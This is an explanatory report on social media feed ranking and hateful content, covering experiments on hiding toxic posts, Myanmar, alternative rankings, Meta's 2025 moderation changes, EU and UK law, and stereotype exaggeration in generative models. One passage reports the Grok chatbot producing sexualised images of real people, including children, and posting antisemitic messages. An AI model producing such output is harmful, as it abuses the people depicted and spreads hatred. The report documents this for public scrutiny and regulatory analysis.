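Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues attribute the harm from hiding toxic posts to lost social contact. Reddit is organised around topics, whereas toxic posts on Facebook and X often come from people the user knows or agrees with. Of the toxic political posts in partisans' Facebook feeds, 48% favoured the user's own side and 11% clearly favoured the other. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD among people who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds, although only the second of two waves of participants answered the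 loneliness question both before and after the six weeks. Anger and the fear of missing out did not change significantly.

There are reasons to be cautious about this unexpected result, which comes from one study. Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled were in the main analysis, although people dropped out at similar rates whether or not toxic posts were hidden from them. All participants used social media mainly on a desktop computer. The result also describes the average reader, not the people whom abusive posts attack. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a much larger sample, but their extension mostly moved, replaced or added posts rather than just hiding toxic ones.

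In a 2018 experiment that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks reported slightly better well-being, by 0.09 SD. Together, the two experiments suggest that some people may be better off without Facebook, but worse off using it without their friends' angrier posts.

### Violence offline

Researchers can learn very little about violence from experiments like these. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, but supporting violence in a survey is very different from committing it. Suppose one user in 100,000 attacks someone in a given year. Then 10,000 study participants would include an average of 0.1 attackers a year. If a hostile feed doubled the risk, the average would be 0.2, and the researchers would probably see no attacks in either case. On a platform with 100 million users, the same doubling would mean 1,000 more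 attackers a year.

Researchers therefore look for accidental interruptions in access to social media. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a 2021 study by the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, who examined attacks on refugees in Germany. When anti-refugee posts were common on Facebook, attacks increased more in towns where more people used the platform. This link weakened during internet or Facebook outages. Outages have little to do with local feelings about refugees, so they work somewhat like random assignment.

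Investigators of the violence in Myanmar had no such comparison. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. For years before that, Facebook users had called the Rohingya animals and invaders. Facebook was by then the main way people in Myanmar used the internet.

In March 2018, Marzuki Darusman, chairman of a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar. The mission's written report, published later that year, was more careful. It called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate and criticised the company's response as slow and ineffective. But it called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and noted that the company could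 not provide figures on hate speech in the country.

Facebook commissioned a review of its role in Myanmar from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility and published it in November 2018. The consultants concluded that before that year Facebook had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed. They also argued that Facebook could not fix the country's human rights problems alone.

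*The Social Atrocity* (2022), an Amnesty International report based on interviews with Rohingya refugees and leaked company documents, went further. It concluded that Meta had substantially contributed to the abuses through its ranking and recommendation systems as well as through poor moderation. According to one of the documents, more than 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against Muslims, came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had been watching something else. This is direct evidence of how the video reached its viewers, but not of what they did after watching it.

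All three investigations found serious failings at Facebook, but none could measure how much violence the platform caused. That would require estimating what would have happened in Myanmar without Facebook, or with a different feed. The army that attacked the Rohingya also spread propaganda against them on Facebook, partly through pages that concealed its involvement, so hateful posts and killings would have risen together even if the posts had persuaded nobody. Deadly attacks on the Rohingya also occurred in 2012, when very few people in Myanmar were online.

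Human rights investigators, unlike experimenters, ask whether a company contributed to an abuse. Under the UN's principles for business, a company can contribute to an abuse that somebody else commits. Investigators judge this from what the company knew, what it did and how people used its product, and they do not have to calculate how many fewer people would have died without the product.

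## Can a feed be ranked differently without losing its users?

A platform can make its feed less hostile and keep most of its users' time if the change is modest. When researchers replaced the ranking on an Indian video platform with random order, people spent 35% less time there. Gentler changes on Facebook, Reddit and X reduced people's combined time on the three by about 2%, although time on X increased. However, these changes had very small effects on users' attitudes.

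### What a platform can change

The simplest alternative is to stop predicting what users will react to and instead show posts in chronological order or draw them at random from everything on the platform. These methods don't reward an insult for attracting replies, but they also don't help users find what they like.

A platform can also keep its ranking method but lower the scores of toxic posts. In the earlier example with X's weights, a recipe scored 0.085 and a political taunt 0.165. Suppose the software multiplied each score by one minus the post's toxicity. A taunt with a toxicity of 0.6 would then score 0.066 and fall below a recipe with a toxicity of zero. This relies on the classifier that measures toxicity, so posts would be ranked wrongly if it misjudged their dialect or insults.

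Bridging-based ranking raises posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. X uses the same idea in Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to misleading posts. Suppose Democrats would rate one post 5 out of 5 and Republicans would rate it 1, while both would rate a second post 3. Both posts average 3, but a system that ranks posts by the lower of the two groups' ratings would put the second post higher.

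Platforms could also rank posts by what users say they want to see. Milli and colleagues did this, but they re-sorted tweets only once, so their study can't show whether people would keep using such a feed. Finally, a platform can limit the reach of accounts that post very often, because a small number of extreme users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts.

### Hiding toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested how much platforms gain from toxic posts. They recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, mostly through Twitter adverts, and had them install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people did. Then, without notice, it began hiding from a randomly chosen group any text that scored above 0.3 on the toxicity classifier Detoxify. Over six weeks it hid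 about 7% of the posts, comments and replies this group would have seen.

People in this group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 9%, and saw 27% fewer adverts there and 6% fewer on Twitter. An index of nine kinds of engagement fell by 0.054 SD across the three platforms. Part of the lost time went to competitors. People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related websites where the extension hid nothing, especially on other social media such as Reddit. They don't seem to have switched to their phones, since they also posted less from the mobile app on Twitter, where the researchers could check.

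The users' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything they wrote. Seeing hostile posts therefore seems to make people more hostile. If a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, people would probably write fewer of them, and the total would fall by more than the number hidden.

A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people helps explain why toxic posts hold attention. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though doing so earned them nothing. In a later task, they seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Profane posts had no such effect, and people found them more entertaining than milder versions.

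This complicates the usual economic argument that people who use a product less must get less out of it. Someone may dislike a nasty post but be unable to resist reading the argument underneath, so hiding the post could reduce their engagement and improve their day. But the 2026 experiment on mental health found that people became lonelier when toxic posts disappeared, so lower use doesn't prove that users are better off either.

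### Random order on an Indian video platform

For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok, called "TipTop" in the study, which has about 200 million users. From February to December 2023, the platform gave 2 million randomly chosen users a feed of posts drawn at random from everything in their language. Another 6 million kept the usual personalised feed. Kalra analysed 231,814 active users of the Hindi version and focused on toxic posts about India's Muslim minority.

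The table shows the change over one month, compared with users who kept the personalised feed.

| | Average user | Users who had seen the most toxic posts before |
|---|---|---|
| All posts viewed | −14% | −23% |
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% | −49% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% | −34% |

Lower use explains only about half of the average fall in toxic views. The rest came from a smaller proportion of toxic posts in the feed. Users with the personalised feed viewed an average of 247 posts in the month, of which 19 (7.7%) were toxic. Users with random order viewed 212, of which about 14 (6.5%) were toxic. Among the users who had previously seen the most toxic posts, the change in the feed's content mattered more than the fall in use.

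Random order had the opposite effect on people who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts. They saw 13 in the month, compared with 10 for similar users with the personalised feed. Personalisation had been showing them fewer of the posts they didn't want, while a random feed gives everyone roughly the platform's average mix.

Users with random feeds were also 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Kalra attributes this to people's largely fixed tastes, which lead them to seek out and share whatever hateful material remains. A model fitted to the data suggests that cutting exposure to toxic posts by 1% reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%. Surveys after the experiment found no difference in political attitudes, and the heaviest viewers of toxic posts reported spending more time on other platforms.

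The 35% fall in time spent is a poor estimate of how much it would fall if only hateful posts were removed, because random order also took away the religious posts and good-morning greetings that many people open the app to find. Kalra also used the model to simulate a feed that mixed random and personalised posts, which reduced the spread of toxic material with less risk of losing users. The experiment itself compared only fully random feeds with the usual ones, which already include a small proportion of random posts.

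### Limiting the most prolific accounts

Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds for its users. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) built three such feeds and randomly assigned them to 2,000 Americans for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement. Another showed recent posts from across the platform in chronological order. The third, called "diversified extremity", started with predicted engagement but penalised toxic political posts and raised constructive ones. It also penalised political posts from anyone who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, a limit that only about 1% of accounts exceed.

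The adjustments for tone can be small. In a pilot version, the researchers multiplied the logarithm of a post's likes by a number between 0.965, for a purely toxic post, and 1.02, for a purely constructive one. If the classifier gives a post a 0.9 probability of being toxic and 0.1 of being constructive, its multiplier is (0.9 × 0.965) + (0.1 × 1.02) = 0.9705. A post with the opposite probabilities gets 1.0145. At these probabilities, a toxic post with 1,000 likes ranks level with a constructive post that has about 740.

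According to Northwestern University, engagement ranking amplified moral outrage and political content most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, relative to the chronological feed. The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

Dropout rates also don't suggest that the diversified feed drove people away. Among people who logged in at least once, 17.2% of those with the diversified feed failed to complete the study, compared with 19.7% for the engagement feed and 21.8% for the chronological one, though these differences are not statistically significant. Participants had to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so the experiment is a weak test of whether people would have stayed by choice.

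The diversified feed showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, which was unintended. Brady and colleagues trace this partly to the limit on frequent posters, who write more toxic posts than other people but also more reasoned political commentary. In addition, about a tenth of the posts the classifier labeled constructive expressed moral outrage, which engagement ranking promotes.

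In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says that the new feed makes no decision about content and only reduces the influence of extreme users. But the scoring formula also penalises toxic posts, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from that penalty and how much from limiting frequent posters.

### Five rankings on three platforms

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues tested five rankings, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers, on Facebook, Reddit and X. Their browser extension sent the first few dozen posts of each feed to a server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them.

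Two of the rankings only reordered the existing posts and comments. "Uprank Bridging" sorted them by the average of six Perspective scores for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also subtracted scores for insults, threats, fearmongering and similar features.

The other three brought in new posts:

- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that defy expectations about the parties, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
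- "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that both average Republicans and average Democrats were predicted to find valuable, using the lower of the two predicted ratings.
- "Add News" inserted stories that matched the user's interests from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

These rankings used software to estimate from a post's text whether people who disagree with each other would both approve of it. None measured whether they actually did. The team did not systematically check the language model's ratings for Diverse Approval, and it dropped a Perspective score for "nuance" after finding that the score mostly measured comment length. A platform copying the first two rankings would also need another classifier, because Jigsaw is shutting Perspective down.

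The table shows each ranking's effect on affective polarisation and minutes of use per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Facebook | Reddit | X | All three platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* | +0.06 |
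| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* | −0.30* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 | −0.03 |

All five estimates show a reduction in polarisation, and the pooled reduction is about 0.03 standard deviations. The experiment was too small to tell which ranking reduces polarisation most. Participants became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own.

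They also rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 SD, on questions such as whether they had made a meaningful connection or seen something that affected them negatively. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts people didn't choose to follow, caused most of this decline.

### Was engagement preserved?

The paper's subtitle describes less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". In its headline results, use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 minutes on Reddit (11%), and rose by 0.32 minutes on X (11%). Across all three platforms, people spent 0.19 fewer minutes a day, or about 11 seconds out of nearly nine minutes. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 24 seconds to a gain of 2. A total loss of much more than 5% is therefore unlikely, but the data don't rule out a smaller one.

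The headline figures also appear to leave out three of the five rankings they are supposed to combine. On every platform, they match the paper's figures for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone to within 0.001 minutes. The other three rankings started about a month later. A simple average of all five gives a loss of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a gain of 0.13 on X. The gain on X is smaller than the headline figure because Diverse Approval reduced use there by half a minute.

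A small combined loss does little to reassure the owner of a single platform. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, despite the headline. He speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that users found the altered versions a relief, while Facebook and Reddit had not gone as far. That would fit the rise in engagement on X under four of the rankings but not the fall under Diverse Approval, and the researchers say they don't know why X was different.

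Still, the results are evidence against the idea that changing a platform's own ranking always reduces use. Facebook users also spent as much time on the platform as before when an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues showed them fewer posts from like-minded sources.

### Do effects this small matter?

A shift of 0.03 SD is far too small for any one person to notice. If polarisation scores follow a bell curve, the shift moves the average user from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 points, from an average of 40. The team compares this reduction with two and a half years of growth in American polarisation, but it is not significant at the 5% level.

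The same shift affects many people when it reaches a whole platform. Suppose that 10% of 100 million users are hostile enough to the other party to refuse to work with its supporters, and that a new ranking lowers everyone's hostility score by 0.027 SD. The share above that threshold falls to about 9.5%, which is roughly 470,000 fewer people. But each of them has only moved from just above the threshold to just below it. Stray and colleagues found no change in support for partisan violence, where a reduction would be most valuable.

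*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, argues that a platform would reduce polarisation more than the experiment did. The experiment's extension didn't work on phones, where most people use social media. Less polarised users also share material that is less polarising, which would reach their friends. Journalists and politicians might change what they post if a new ranking rewarded them for it.

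The first of these arguments is the strongest, because participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. The experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues supports the second, since users' own posts became less toxic. The third could work in either direction, because people who write for an audience may also learn to imitate whatever a bridging classifier scores highly. No experiment on a few thousand scattered users can measure this, because writers have no reason to adapt to so few readers.

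### What a platform stands to lose

A calmer feed costs Facebook little per person. In 2022 it charged American advertisers $6.72 to show an advert a thousand times. Participants who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds saw 2.3 fewer Facebook adverts a day, a loss of about 1.5 cents a day, or $5.60 a year. If 100 million users reacted the same way, Facebook would lose more than $500 million a year. This is a rough upper estimate, because the participants were unusually heavy desktop users and advertisers might pay more to appear in a calmer feed.

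There is little sign that advertisers would make up the difference. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many complained about the content beside their adverts, and the price of a thousand views fell from $1.75 to $0.68 the next year. By 2024 it had recovered to $2.23. This is weak evidence because much else changed at the company in those years, but it doesn't suggest that toxicity causes a lasting fall in advert prices.

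A company that makes its feed less hostile on its own also bears all the losses and gets only part of the benefit. Its users spend some of their time on competitors' apps instead, and in India the people who had seen the most hate were the most likely to do so. If they find the same material there, society benefits less than the platform would estimate from its own data. Kalra therefore argues for rules that cover all platforms.

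In the interview with Kellogg Insight, Brady is more optimistic about companies' own motives. He thinks chasing short-term engagement has been very profitable but will bring diminishing returns, since people are starting to use social media less. None of the four experiments lasted long enough to test this. The longest, in India, ran for less than a year, and a company might need several years to learn whether a pleasant feed keeps users whom an irritating one would eventually lose.

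Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building open-source feeds for Bluesky and related apps. Users there can pick their own ranking, so no company has to give up revenue first. But the people who choose such a feed may be those who were already trying to avoid hostile posts.

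## What have platforms done about hateful content, and what does the law require?

Large platforms ban hateful content and use software and people to enforce their rules. Meta loosened its rules in January 2025 and stopped searching for most violations. By the third quarter of that year, it was acting on 79% fewer hateful items on Facebook. Meta says hateful content did not become more common, but an outside count found more of it in comments to American politicians. EU and UK laws now require platforms to assess and reduce the risks from such content. The EU's first fine under its law, €120 million against X, was for misleading design and poor transparency, not for hateful posts.

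### How moderation works

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bans direct attacks on people because of characteristics such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. Users may attack a religion's teachings but may not compare its followers to pigs. The policy has two tiers. The more serious one covers dehumanising comparisons, slurs and Holocaust denial, and the other covers insults and calls for exclusion. Users may quote a slur to condemn it or use one about themselves if their intention is clear.

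Classifiers help enforce such rules by scoring posts. Software can remove the posts with the highest scores, send uncertain ones to a human reviewer, and demote others, which leaves them online but shows them to fewer people. In 2023 X began demoting many hateful posts under the slogan "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach".

Even an accurate classifier gets many of its flags wrong when hateful posts are rare. Suppose 200 in every million posts are hateful, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest. It flags 180 hateful posts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so 85% of its flags are wrong. With a higher threshold for flagging, it would make fewer of these mistakes but miss more hateful posts.

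Human reviewers can correct such errors, but Meta is replacing most of them. AI did half of the company's content review by June 2026, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that its AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Hate speech may be harder to judge, since even people disagree about it.

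Users can appeal against moderation decisions, but *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes AI deleting accounts by mistake and often handling the appeals too. A few cases reach the Oversight Board, which Meta funds and which can overrule the company. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake that contained hate speech against refugees.

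Community Notes, which Meta has also adopted, can't do much about an insult that makes no factual claim. Many notes also don't appear because people on opposing sides must first agree on them. On X, only 5.7% of proposed notes about election content appeared in the month before the 2024 US election, according to *India's Hate Speech Crisis and the Myth of Neutral Platforms* (Sathuluri, 2026).

All these tools deal with one post or account at a time, so organised groups can get around them. Facebook and Instagram banned the Indian politician T. Raja Singh in 2020. Sathuluri cites a 2024 report that found he still had more than 1.1 million followers and group members on the two platforms, through proxy accounts, fan pages and supporters' groups.

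### What prevalence measures

Prevalence is the share of all views that are of posts that break the rules. If prevalence is 0.02%, a billion views include 200,000 views of violating posts. A user who sees 500 posts a day would see a violating post about every ten days on average, though people in hostile groups would see far more.

Prevalence is more informative than the number of removals, which can rise either because moderators improve or because users post more hate. But platforms calculate prevalence themselves, under their own rules. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Meta promised an independent audit by the accounting firm EY. EY later found that Meta had calculated its figures fairly, but it judged them against Meta's criteria and did not assess whether those criteria were appropriate.

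Meta estimates prevalence by labelling a sample of views, so a change in labelling can look like a change in content. In late 2025, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. Meta also said it would use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports, which could make them harder to compare with earlier ones.

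When a platform changes its rules, the change can hide a real increase in views of hateful posts. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 views are of hateful posts, and the company then decides to allow the posts that account for a quarter of those views. Measured prevalence falls to 15 in 100,000. If hateful posts of every kind then get a third more views, measured prevalence returns to 20, and the company can truthfully report that it has not increased.

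### Meta's changes in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would drop restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. He called the restrictions "out of touch with mainstream discourse", according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press's *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*.

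Meta's new rules let users call gay and transgender people mentally ill. They also let users argue that women should not hold military, police or teaching jobs, and make the same argument about gay people on religious grounds. Meta deleted its explicit bans on describing women as property, on calling transgender people "it", and on saying "I hate" about a protected group. It also deleted a statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*).

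Meta also changed how it enforces its rules. It used to scan for every kind of violation with automated filters, but now uses them mainly for severe ones, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and relies on users to report the rest.

Zuckerberg's other main reason was that the filters removed too many legitimate posts. Benjamin Good, a Meta policy director, gave an example to an Australian royal commission on antisemitism in July 2026. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Jewish users told him that Meta's systems had removed their posts speaking out against antisemitism. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports his testimony.

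Free-speech groups disagreed about Meta's changes. FIRE, an American group, said the changes closely matched its recommendations. The digital rights group EFF (2025) at first welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation makes mistakes, some of which had censored LGBTQ content. After reading the new rules, EFF objected that Meta was applying its new standard selectively, particularly by allowing more speech against LGBTQ people.

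### What happened after the changes

Meta acted on 5.8 million hateful items on Facebook in the last quarter of 2024. The number fell to 3.4 million in the next quarter, the lowest since 2018 according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). By the third quarter of 2025, it had fallen to 1.2 million. The royal commissioner asked Good for a plausible explanation of the 79% drop, and Good said he didn't know. Looser rules and less scanning would each reduce removals, but the totals can't show how much each contributed.

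Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. When it had earlier reported a fall of about 50%, it didn't explain how it calculated the figure. If it counted total mistakes, much of the improvement could come from removing less content.

The share of enforcement actions that are correct is a better measure. In the first half of 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These percentages leave out hateful posts that Meta never acted on.

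The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, looked for such posts in nearly 8 million Facebook comments to 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party. It compared the six months before the policy change with the six months after. The counts below come from Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, and the shares are calculated from them.

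| Kind of comment | Number before | Number after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 6,900 | 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | 100% | 100% |

Hateful comments more than quadrupled, but the politicians also received two and a half times as many comments overall. As a share of all comments, hate rose by 71% and threats by 66%, while bullying did not change. The raw numbers also matter because the politicians received all of the extra messages.

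It is hard to say how much of the increase Meta's new rules caused, because the company began recommending more political content at about the same time and Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. CCDH labelled the comments using language models that were about 79% accurate. Labelling errors could inflate the counts, but they would explain the rise only if they became more common after January 2025.

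An ADL study of 337,763 comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress has the same problem. The Jerusalem Post reports that hateful and non-hateful comments on those pages both increased sharply from 4 February 2025.

Meta replied to CCDH that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Meta and CCDH could both be right, because comments to politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, and Meta now measures prevalence under looser rules. Settling the question would require applying the old rules to a random sample of content views from before and after the change, and only Meta has the data for that.

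The new system also depends on Meta acting on users' reports. In early 2026, ADL researchers used Instagram's ordinary reporting tool to report 150 accounts and 103 posts that they considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed about 18 of the 253 (7%), according to Israel National News. This suggests that reporting is a weak replacement for automated scanning, but ADL chose the examples, so the removal rate for reports in general could be different.

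### Hate speech on X since 2022

After buying Twitter in October 2022, Elon Musk cut its moderation staff and restored many suspended accounts. CCDH found that the use of derogatory terms for gay men rose by 58% and of those for transgender people by 62%, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Such counts are easy to repeat, but they include slurs that people quote or reclaim, and they miss hateful posts that contain no slur.

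Daniel Hickey and colleagues followed the platform for longer in *X under Musk's leadership* (2025). Until at least May 2023, the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher than in the months before Musk bought the platform, and likes on hateful posts doubled. The increase started just before he took over, and the researchers did not attribute it to any particular policy.

Musk said in November 2022 that views of hate speech had fallen by a third from their level before a recent spike. His claim could be true even if users were posting more hate speech, since demotion is meant to reduce views rather than posts, but the doubling of likes suggests otherwise. The 2024 audit by Morosini and colleagues also found extra toxicity in X's ranked feed, though not every toxic post is hateful.

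X sued CCDH in August 2023, alleging that the group had cost it tens of millions of dollars by driving advertisers away. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024.

### Classifiers that misread dialect

Automated moderation can itself discriminate. Maarten Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used collections of labelled tweets for *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

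Some of the bias came from the people who labelled the tweets. When the researchers told raters that a tweet was probably in African American English, the raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The words were the same, so raters who lacked that information must have been misreading the dialect.

An average can hide a higher error rate for one dialect. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts in standard English and 4% of those in African American English, and that African American English makes up 5% of all harmless posts. The overall error rate is 2.1%, almost the same as the rate for standard English. Meta's global accuracy figures have the same limitation because they combine all dialects and languages.

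Telling raters about dialect, or recruiting raters who speak the dialect, can improve the labels. Mengzhou Xia and colleagues tried to correct the classifier itself in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020). They trained one model to detect hate and a second to guess the dialect from the first model's internal calculations. Penalising the first model whenever the second guessed correctly reduced false alarms on African American English, with little loss of accuracy.

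In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Xuhui Zhou and colleagues found that existing debiasing methods did little to stop classifiers from associating dialect with toxicity. Correcting the training labels worked better.

### What EU and UK law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) relies on other EU laws and national laws to define illegal content, including hate speech, so a post can comply with Meta's rules and still break German law. Under the DSA, most platforms must let users report illegal content, give reasons for removals, and offer an appeal process that is not fully automated.

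Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess each year how their design and algorithms could spread illegal content or threaten fundamental rights. They must then reduce the risks they find, for example by changing how they recommend posts. They must also pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

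These platforms must also offer at least one version of each feed that does not use profiling, such as a chronological one, though they don't have to make it the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled that Meta had made this option too hard to find and keep. It ordered the company to keep Dutch users on the feed they chose instead of switching them back to the profiled one.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, including material that stirs up racial or religious hatred, and to take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. Platforms must protect children from hateful content even when it is legal.

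Ministers dropped a proposed duty on content that is legal but harmful to adults. Instead, the Act provides for the largest services to give adults tools to see less abuse and hatred. It does not give users a right to a feed without profiling. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

### Enforcement and the free-speech objections

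The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first penalty under the DSA. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users, that its public record of adverts was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to data. Outsiders need such data to check X's claims about hate speech.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies, calling them an important step in the right direction (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X has six months to carry them out (Novinky.cz, *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X*, 2026). X is still challenging the fine in court, and in September the US Justice Department backed its case. A Commission spokesperson defended the EU's "sovereign right" to make such laws (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

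Grok, the chatbot on X, has led to a more direct test of the duty to reduce risks. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had it alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them undressed or in sexual positions. The Commission and Ofcom each opened an investigation in January 2026. The Commission also widened an older case about X's recommendation system to cover the company's move to ranking posts with Grok.

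Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images from Grok at 23,000 or more. She asks what regulators can achieve with more contested content if they can't enforce the law against these images, which are plainly illegal. Regulators and courts often disagree about where hate speech begins. Grok has also posted antisemitic messages, but the 2026 investigations focus on the images.

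The DSA has also put pressure on Meta. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content and to appeal. By November 2026 Meta had made reporting easier for EU users, according to *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users* (Hutchinson, 2026).

Opponents of these laws argue that they encourage companies to delete legal speech. Platforms risk a large fine for leaving illegal posts up, but removing too much mostly annoys their users. The removal of Jewish users' posts against antisemitism shows that excessive removal can harm the people the rules are meant to protect. The DSA's main safeguards require platforms to explain removals and hear appeals, which helps only if somebody reviews the decision properly.

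American companies also object to foreign regulators restricting speech that the US Constitution protects. The message board 4chan sued Ofcom in a US court in August 2025 on these grounds. Two months later Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information.

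## How do generative models exaggerate stereotypes?

Generative models can produce text and images that are more stereotyped than the material they learned from. This happens partly because many systems favour the most typical output, and partly because short prompts such as "a photo of a nurse" leave the system to fill in details such as gender. Exaggeration is common, but some image generators depict a more balanced workforce than the real one, and language models shrink or reverse some real-world disparities.

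### How 70% becomes 100%

Bias starts with lopsided data from the web, but training a language model on such data doesn't necessarily make the imbalance worse. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training rewards it for giving a high probability to the word that actually came next. If 70% of the nurses in the data are women, the model scores best on average by giving "she" a probability of 70% and "he" 30%, which matches the data.

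A generative model can exaggerate a stereotype when it turns probabilities into a single output. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to a nurse being a woman. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 70% of the nurses it produces will be women, but if it always picks the most likely option, all of them will be.

Training that rewards only correct answers pushes a system towards always giving the most likely answer. If 70% of nurses are women, a system that has to guess each nurse's gender will be right 70% of the time by always guessing "woman". If it guesses "woman" 70% of the time and "man" 30% of the time, it will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

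Many systems fall between these two extremes. Language models have a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the 70% and 30% become 0.49 and 0.09 before rescaling, so 84% of the nurses are women, and at temperatures near zero almost all of them are.

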